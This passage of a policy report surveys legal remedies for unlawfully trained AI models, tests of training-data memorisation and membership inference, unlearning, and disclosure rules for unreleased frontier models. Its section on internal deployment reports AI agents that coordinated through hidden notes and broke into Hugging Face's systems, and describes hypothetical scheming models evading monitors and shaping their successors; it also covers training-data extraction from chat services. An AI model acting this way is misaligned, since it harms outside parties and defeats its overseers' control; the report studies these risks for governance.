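No regulator has applied disgorgement to a leading foundation model. One reason is that none of the earlier orders followed a full trial, so no court has had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy its main product. A small app company with a weak case may accept deletion to end the matter, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would fight the order.

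Such a developer could also reasonably argue that deletion would be disproportionate. Cambridge Analytica built its models to exploit the Facebook data, whereas a foundation model may have learned from trillions of words, of which only a tiny fraction were obtained unlawfully. Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require deleting the model even if its training data included only one stolen photograph. Innocent customers would lose a tool they depend on, and the developer couldn't recall copies of any weights it had released. But if the size of the training set alone protects a model, companies have a reason to mix stolen data with as much other data as possible. A regulator could avoid that result by ordering the developer to retrain the model within a fixed period or give up its profits from it.

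Another obstacle is proving that the data went into that particular model, which outsiders can seldom do without the developer's records.

Politics has also made orders to delete data and algorithms less likely. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) traces the change to a January 2025 order in which President Trump told agencies to review earlier actions that conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew a Biden-era order against the AI writing service Rytr. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained available. He was speaking on the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, which required no deletion.

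Clarifai then deleted the OkCupid photographs anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026, although the agency hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. The publicity and questions from Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, may have had more effect than the settlement. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models. It told Trahan's office that it hadn't shared the data with anyone else, which leaves open whether customers had used the models or built other models from them.

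The Character.AI sale could be the next test. On 20 November the states asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale, citing the FTC's earlier orders. Jones supports them, and adds that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has also named model deletion as a possible remedy. Proof may be easier than usual here, because Character.AI told its buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The judge could order someone to examine those records before the models are transferred. But the models are a large part of what the buyer is paying for, and any reduction in the price would leave less money for the creditors.

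## Can an outsider tell what a model was trained on, and can the data be removed?

Outsiders seldom get training records like those Character.AI says it kept, so they have to look for evidence in the model itself. A model may reproduce a passage from its training data, which is strong evidence but uncommon. More often, training on a passage only slightly raises the probability the model assigns to it, which is weak evidence that any single document was used.

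### Why models repeat some passages and not others

Researchers measure memorisation mainly by extraction, which means giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues with the exact words that follow. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most likely continuation of the first four words is that number, the number is extractable. The standard test prompts the model with 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 38 words, and checks whether it produces the next 50.

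In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had already recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these appeared in only one training document. For the 2022 study, the researchers tested GPT-Neo models of four sizes on passages from their known training set, and deliberately chose many that occurred repeatedly. A model with ten times as many weights reproduced another 19 per cent of the passages. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training set, but reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times much more often. Longer prompts also increased extraction. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 per cent when prompted with 450.

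A good model might guess some of these endings without having memorised them. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so GPT-Neo had memorised most of the passages it completed.

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the training themselves. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data at random, between zero and 256 times each. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. A model that received the texts only in the first quarter of its training showed no memorisation of them by the end, while one that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual.

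Recent work broadly confirms these patterns. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) again found that larger models memorise more, but the rate varied a lot between model families, and more capable models didn't always memorise more. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that longer prompts still make extraction easier in three models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) cautions about short passages, because a model can produce a common phrase such as "United States of America" without having memorised any particular document.

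These results suggest that an agency's fine-tuned model may be more prone to memorisation than its base model. An email that appears once among trillions of words in pre-training will probably not be memorised. Fine-tuning comes last, uses a much smaller dataset and often passes over it several times, all of which should make memorisation more likely. The experiments above concern pre-training, so extending them to fine-tuning is an inference.

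### Whole books, and books that leave almost nothing

A low average rate of memorisation can hide books that a model has memorised almost completely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 downloadable models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from a large collection of pirated books, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta, was extractable from any of the models.

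A long exact match is convincing because chance can't plausibly explain it. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, it will produce 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Cooper and co-authors counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1 per cent. When they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained, no passage came close to that threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

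Users can sometimes extract training text, including books, through an ordinary chat service. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without any trick to get round safeguards, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Most of the researchers' attempts with other books and models recovered 10 per cent or less.

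Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the internet, but private emails usually aren't, so failing to extract one from a model is very weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given document was in a model's training data. The tester needs the document's exact text, runs it through the model and records the probability the model gives each actual next token. The document's score, L, is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities.

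A high score alone proves little, because any competent model predicts a form letter well. The tester therefore scores the same document with a reference model, ideally one that differs from the target only in not having this document in its training data, and takes the difference:

L(target) − L(reference)

The tester also computes this difference for comparable documents known to be outside the training data, and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, such as 1 per cent, exceed. The tester flags any document whose difference is above the threshold.

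In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried one of the strongest known membership inference tests, training more than 4,000 reference models for it. They measured success as the chance that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random document from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under realistic training conditions, this figure never reached 0.7. It rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when one small model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

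Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Beforehand, they formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

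Even with this reference, which no real outsider would have, the basic test caught only 3.8 per cent of the new documents inserted once, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A refined version caught 8.8 per cent. One exposure raised a document's probability on average, but by less than the natural variation between documents. The test did better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, catching 52 per cent with a threshold set specially for them. Repetition also made documents easier to detect. For scientific papers, the basic test caught 41 per cent after four copies and 79 per cent after eight.

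Without a reference model, the tests barely beat guessing on documents inserted once into the training data. Wei and colleagues found similar results in a model eight times larger.

### One flag and a thousand documents

Suppose a clinic suspects that a developer trained a model on its patients' messages. The clinic's test flags 5 per cent of messages that were in the training data and 1 per cent of those that were not, roughly as in the OLMo experiment. The clinic thinks any particular message had a 10 per cent chance of being included.

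Among 1,000 such messages, 100 would be in the training data and about 5 of those would get a flag. About 9 of the other 900 would get one too. If a message gets a flag, the probability that it was in the training data is therefore

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 5/14 ≈ 36 per cent.

The flag raises the probability from 10 to 36 per cent, but it is still more likely to be a false alarm. The absence of a flag lowers the probability only to about 9.6 per cent.

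Suppose the developer took either the whole archive or none of it, and the clinic tests 1,000 messages. The clinic should get about 50 flags if the developer took the archive and about 10 if not. Chance would normally shift the 10 by only about three either way, so 50 flags would, in theory, be overwhelming evidence that the developer took the archive.

This calculation assumes the messages are independent. If they come from a few long conversations in which each reply quotes the one before, a single false alarm can repeat many times. The clinic also assumed the developer took everything or nothing. If it took a tenth of the messages, the expected number of flags is only 14, which could easily occur by chance.

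The most dangerous assumption is that the false alarm rate is 1 per cent. If the developer never took the clinic's messages but trained on many from other clinics, the model would predict clinic messages in general better, and the real false alarm rate might be 5 per cent. At that rate, the test would produce the same 50 flags even though the developer had not used the clinic's messages, and testing more messages would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong answer.

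In the OLMo experiment, for example, scientific papers that the researchers had deliberately left out of training still became more probable. This increase was almost twice the additional increase from including a paper. When sets of 13 left-out papers were compared with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

The clinic therefore needs similar messages that it knows the developer never had. Many testers have used documents written after the developer stopped collecting data, but these mention later events, so some simple programs can tell them from the earlier documents without consulting the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, conclude that nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the false alarm rate for a commercial model, because nobody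 can retrain it without the disputed data to see what would happen.

They also reject comparisons with unpublished drafts. If J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne, a model whose developer had removed every page of her books from the training data would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews and fan sites use that name. This objection is much weaker for private messages, since hardly anyone reviews or quotes them online.

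The general conclusion also seems too strong when suitable comparison documents exist. With matched pairs and the near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model. A clinic could try this if it had kept a random half of its archive on a separate system, but probably not if it had uploaded everything.

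People whose calls an agency intercepts face a further obstacle, because testing whether a model was trained on a text depends on the exact wording, and they don't have the transcripts. When the OLMo researchers inserted papers in one text format and tested them in another, they measured only about a third of the effect.

### Planted markers

An owner who plants a marker before anyone copies the data doesn't need to search for comparable documents. In the simplest version, a publisher draws a meaningless string at random from a large set and hides it in a web page. Later the publisher compares the probability the model assigns to that string with the probabilities it assigns to the strings that could have been drawn instead. If there were 1,000 possible strings and the hidden one ranks among the ten most probable, the chance that a model not trained on the marker would rank it that high is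 at most 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues show that if a marker counts as detected when it ranks in the top k of N candidates, the false alarm rate is at most k/N. The proof requires a truly random draw and a string that nobody has reason to repeat elsewhere.

The false alarm rate is easy to control, but detection also depends on the model memorising the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), adding sentences of fewer than 50 tokens made documents no easier to detect in a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the sentences were repeated 100 times. Longer sequences worked when repeated up to 1,000 times, but that much repetition could make a document unpleasant to read. Bigger models may need less repetition. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) reports that it is feasible to detect random markers spread across a collection in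 a model with 176 billion weights, and suggests that even small collections could be enough.

Developers often remove repeated passages before training, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this can also remove the markers. Newer designs hide the signal in the writing itself. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes markers that steer a model towards certain topics and remain detectable after the whole text has been paraphrased. The method in *Leave No TRACE* (2025) slightly changes word choice throughout a dataset and then looks for the same bias in a fine-tuned model's answers.

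A marker has to be in place before the data is taken, so it can't help the millions of people whose messages are already in an archive. An organisation could add one to its emails from now on, but it would still need some way to query the suspected model.

### A chat window, the weights or the logs

An auditor who has only a chat window can ask the model to continue a text and look for long exact matches, or check whether a planted marker appears in its answers. Ordinary membership inference is ruled out on most chat services because it needs token probabilities, which they don't reveal. The operator may also filter out passages that the model has memorised, so the auditor would not see them.

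An auditor who has the weights can compute every probability directly, without filters. Cooper and colleagues could therefore calculate that a model would reproduce a passage only once in a thousand attempts without running those attempts. Weights are particularly useful if an agency has fine-tuned a public model, because anyone can download the original and use it as the reference, though the OLMo experiment suggests that such a reference is fairly weak. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant doesn't hide the evidence, since 89 per cent of the average effect remained after it in the same experiment.

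With the training data and logs, an auditor can search for the document directly. Banaei and colleagues searched the whole 8.3-terabyte training set of OLMo 2 for exact overlaps of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 documents they had believed were new. A search like this can miss paraphrases, but it doesn't need a reference model or a guess about false alarms. But the developer supplies the logs, so the auditor must be sure that they are complete and belong to this model.

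### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit in advance how much anyone can learn about a single record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, including the record can multiply a probability by at most about 1.1. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7, and if ε is 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the words "differentially private" mean little without the number.

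The formula also limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, a test can flag training documents at most e^ε times as often as other documents. The clinic's test flagged 5 per cent of training documents and 1 per cent of others, which would be impossible against a model with an ε below about 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to one record at a time and weakens quickly for groups. For a group of 100 records, the limit on ε is 100 times as large. Someone with hundreds of emails in the dataset therefore gets much less protection, unless the developer treats all of one person's emails as a single record. Carlini and colleagues note that, for the same reason, differential privacy doesn't prevent a model from memorising text that appears many times. It also doesn't necessarily hide that a developer used a whole archive.

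The protection lowers model quality. The developer usually caps each record's influence on every adjustment of the weights, then adds random noise, which also blurs useful patterns. Averaging over more examples at each step reduces the damage but takes more computing power. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues described private training as generally expensive and slow, with poor results. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since shown how to predict the trade-off between computing power, privacy and quality. *VaultGemma* (2025), which builds on that method, describes a privately trained version of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. Private training of a language model is therefore practical, but with the same computing power a smaller ε still means a worse model.

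For an intelligence agency, the bigger drawback may be the loss of rare facts. With a small ε, a model can learn a dialect from millions of calls but can't reliably learn something that only one caller mentioned. That would be fine for a translation tool but would defeat the purpose of a model like Unit 8200's, which officers reportedly hoped would answer questions about particular people. Feldman's proposed safe harbour would probably work for tools that need only general patterns, but an agency that wants its model to recall individual reports has a strong reason to choose a large ε or no limit at all.

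### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove a document from a model is to delete it from the dataset and retrain. Exact unlearning means producing a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained this way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this as computationally infeasible for large language models. One method divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that only some of the training must be repeated after a deletion, but according to the survey even this takes too many computing resources at that scale.

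That judgement is about full training. An agency that has fine-tuned a downloaded model still has the original, so it could delete an email and repeat only the fine-tuning, which costs far less. It could also group messages by the month in which their legal time limit expires and retrain once a month, ahead of each deadline. This wouldn't satisfy an order for immediate deletion. But it makes American agencies' deletion duties look more workable than if they had to rebuild a foundation model each time an email expired.

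Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves almost as if it had never been trained on the data. It takes much less computation, but the results so far are poor. Wei and colleagues tried three methods to make their largest model forget half of the passages and biographies they had inserted 256 times, while keeping the rest. No method reached the target. All three weakened the model's memory of the unwanted texts but also damaged its performance on similar texts it was supposed to keep.

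A little further training can also quickly restore knowledge that a model was made to "forget", according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers think existing removal methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal calculations, which later training easily reverses. Their method targets weaker patterns and resisted this recovery substantially better on three datasets, but resisting one kind of attack doesn't prove that the knowledge was deleted.

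A model may not output an email even when the email can still be recovered from its weights. An auditor who can only chat with the model can't distinguish this from real deletion. An auditor with access to the weights can fine-tune a copy on related material and check whether it then outputs the email, but if it doesn't, a better method might still recover it.

Ordinary further training also weakens old traces, but unevenly. In the OLMo experiment, documents used early in the final training stage kept at most about 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of that stage. A developer can't rely on further training to meet a duty to delete data.

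### What could a court prove about an unreleased model?

An outsider can't run any of these tests on an unreleased model unless a court orders access or an inspector with the right powers demands it. A claimant may struggle to get a court order without already having some evidence that the model exists and contains the data, usually from a leak, a contract or a witness.

Once a court has access, a long and distinctive passage that the model reproduces is good proof that the text was in its training data, although the developer may have got it from another source. Such proof can affect the outcome of a case. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the American rulings on Anthropic and Meta, both judges noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. By contrast, a German court found in a case against OpenAI that text memorised in a model can itself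 be an infringing copy, though that ruling is under appeal.

With the weights and suitable comparison documents, an expert could also make a strong case that a developer had used a whole archive of messages, but could rarely prove the use of a single email that the model doesn't repeat. The engineer in Ohio would therefore be unlikely to prove that the NSA had used her email, even with her own copy of it and court-ordered access to the agency's model.

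Proving that data is absent is even harder. No test of the model's answers or weights can establish that an agency never used a particular call, or that it has removed every trace of one. Complete training records could show that the call was never used. If it was used, the agency could show that it had removed every trace by retraining the model without the call while witnesses watched.

Unlike an outsider, an inspector of a secret programme could make the agency set aside a random half of its intercepts before training starts. If the agency later claimed to have trained only on the other half, the inspector could compare the two halves, much as the OLMo researchers did with their coin tosses. This would work for a large collection, but only if the inspector knew about the programme before training began.

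## What must a company disclose about a powerful model it has not released?

Outsiders can't test a model that only a company's staff can use, so they depend on what the company reports. California requires the largest developers to publish their general safety procedures and to send state officials confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from January 2027. None of the three states requires a developer to tell the public that a particular unreleased model exists. The federal government has its own arrangement for testing new models but hasn't published the rules.

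### Why the strongest models stay inside for months

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The companies use part of that time for safety tests and improvements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, but it didn't plan to release that one for months.

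Staff also use unreleased models for their work. Google's engineers have a coding assistant, trained on the company's private data, that nobody else can use. Anthropic said its employees used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development and became about four times as productive on average. Selling such a tool helps a company's competitors catch up. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) therefore expect companies to release less over time and to keep some systems internal for as long as they use them.

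A company may also hold a model back for safety. Anthropic withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. It instead gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. An outsider who knows only that a company has delayed a release can't easily tell whether it is being careful or protecting its lead.

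Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any model doing sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition is more useful for regulation, because under the narrower one a company could avoid the rules by offering the model to a few customers.

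### Loss of control and undetected power

Stix and colleagues have two main concerns about internal deployment. The first is that a company could lose control of a model. They worry particularly about "scheming", where a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If the company used a scheming model to help build its successor, the model could gain access to more computers and influence its successor's training before anyone noticed.

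Tests shortly before a public release would come too late to prevent this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It recommended testing models for dangerous abilities before most staff can use them, and added that a powerful model is a risk even if nobody is using it, because a thief could copy the weights.

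Events in 2026 have made loss of control less hypothetical. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI's security researchers explained how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents involved in testing an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They later used the notes to share partial attack methods and divide up the work. The agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks, not to undermine OpenAI, so the incident isn't clear evidence of scheming, but it shows that an unreleased model can lead to harm outside the company.

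The other concern is that a company could become powerful without outsiders noticing. A developer whose models greatly speed up its own research might gain enough economic and political influence to disrupt democratic institutions. This concern is more speculative, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their internal models. Such a rise in power would also be harder to detect than a break-in, because a hacked company may report the attack, while rapid progress inside a laboratory has no immediate victim to report it.

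### Four categories of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They propose that developers answer questions in four categories:

- Capabilities: how the internal model is related to released ones, how it scores on a few public tests of AI research ability, how far ahead it is in areas such as hacking, and what share of the company's computing power for running models goes to internal ones.
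- Usage: what the model works on, how long it runs without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the company's training system a human expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitoring.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it would do if the model behaved in a worrying way.

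Companies have reasons to keep some of this confidential. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run long before release, and might push rivals to speed up their own research. A description of the model's tasks could show how the company builds its products. Details of a monitoring system could help a hacker, or the model itself, to evade it. A company may also want to withhold some answers because they would be embarrassing.

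The paper's solution is for companies to publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. This protects most trade secrets and lets a regulator examine a monitoring system without publicly revealing how to defeat it. It does less to protect companies from embarrassment, because a regulator may still find their practices inadequate, but finding such problems is partly the purpose of reporting to a regulator.

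Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly change how they use their internal models. They accept that outsiders would struggle to check the reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because public statements leave a record that regulators can later compare with the facts. This seems too optimistic, because only a few officials can see confidential reports, and those officials may not learn the facts unless something goes wrong.

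Independent inspection would help more. In 2026 four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR could do this work only because the companies agreed.

None of the proposed questions covers the model's training data. A company that had secretly trained an internal model on its customers' messages could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the messages. The laws on training-data summaries don't apply to internal models, so they wouldn't require the company to disclose this either.

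### Three state laws and a European code

California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. A company that ignores its own published rule for internal models therefore breaks the law.

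A developer has to publish a report on a particular model only when it makes the model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. If only staff use the model, the developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

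New York's law is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's financial regulator must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Large developers must also tell the office who owns them before they develop or run a frontier model in the state, which gives officials a list of developers but not of their models.

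Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same template. A developer's framework must cover internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the confidential summaries go to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for an American state. An auditor could compare what a company promised about internal models with what its staff do. The audits don't start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

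The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's requirement that the report describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing or evaluating other models. The report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company may never have to write one for a model it keeps internal.

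| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the public gets | What only officials get | What a company may redact | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Framework; a report on each deployed model | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million per violation |
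| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | The same | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | The same, plus audit findings from 2028 | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Probably the same, since it follows the same template | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Partly, in reports on models that go on the market | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | None in the code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

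In California and New York, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can check a suspicious redaction later. But neither law requires the company to send officials the full version when it publishes the redacted one.

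The state laws address Apollo's first concern much better than its second. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out largely on its own, or a model that evades control. A company could use a hidden model to become enormously powerful, or to search millions of private messages, without meeting any part of that definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer needn't assess what an agency lawfully does with its model.

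Even loss of control isn't always reportable. In California and New York, loss of control or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face isn't known to have injured anyone. A developer might still have to report such a case under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

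The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company that was funded by investors, kept its best models internal and sold very little could stay below $500 million in annual revenue. California would then not require a framework or summaries from it, even though it would be behaving just as Apollo fears. The biggest developers currently earn far more than the threshold.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, or 3 per cent. The American laws therefore rely more on a company's fear of bad publicity, which is a weak threat when the summaries are confidential.

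### The June order and the secret benchmark

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump rejected an earlier draft that asked for 90 days, saying he didn't want to slow American companies down. DiMolfetta reports that the order expressly prohibits a compulsory licensing or approval system.

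Developers cannot opt out of the first step, in which the government decides which models count as covered. The NSA helps run a classified test of models' hacking ability, and its director makes the decision after consulting other agencies. Officials tell a developer the result only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that developers can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label.

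The NSA also has an interest in the models it classifies. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants access to "all the models". The New York Times reported that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency's hacking experience makes it well qualified to judge whether a model is good at hacking. But it may also want to use the models it examines, and outsiders can't see how it keeps its assessments separate from that interest.

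On 4 August the White House presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration had no plans to publish it.

Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Several officials from different agencies will run the review, and the models will stay in high-security environments that log all access.

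The framework may also restrict how a company's own employees use a model while the government reviews it. If that report is accurate, the restriction would be an unusually direct limit on internal deployment. But it would last at most 30 days and come at the end of development, when staff might already have used the model for months. The government might not review a model at all if the company never intends to release it.

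The government has reportedly become more secretive about its civilian testing too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had published evaluations of models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd cited a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's work on cybersecurity, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible because its findings help researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

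### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the government restrict technology that could reach foreigners, and Congress designed them mainly for goods and technical know-how. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 while the restrictions were in force. The administration later lifted them.

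In practice, this comes close to a licensing system. A developer that knows the government can take a model off the market within days has a strong reason to submit the next one for review, even if review is officially voluntary.

Because of this episode, the unpublished framework matters more than a voluntary one normally would. A company that doesn't know what counts as a national security risk can't tell which features might lead to a ban, or show a court that officials have treated it differently from a competitor.

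### Should the testing rules be secret?

There are good reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. Publishing a hacking test could reveal unrepaired flaws in real software, and hostile governments would learn from the results which models are worth stealing. A developer that knew the exact questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it. METR, which generally favours openness, accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and that keeping a model's abilities secret offers some protection.

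These reasons apply to the test questions and some of the results. They are much less convincing for the definitions, the list of officials who carry out the review, the rules on employees' access or the choice of trusted partners. A hacker would gain little from learning any of these, and the government could publish them and still classify the test.

Smaller developers worry about the framework's effect on the market. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the discussion of it. The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights, and some developers of these models fear that customers will prefer closed products that seem to have government approval. Others think the exclusion could help them because they will face fewer obstacles. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, since companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release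 their weights.

Advocates of stricter regulation and of looser regulation both object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, fears an arbitrary "de facto licensing regime". Neither side can judge the current rules without seeing them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, argues that a civilian agency should oversee AI, where people can see and question that oversight.

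### The FRONTIER Act as a civilian alternative

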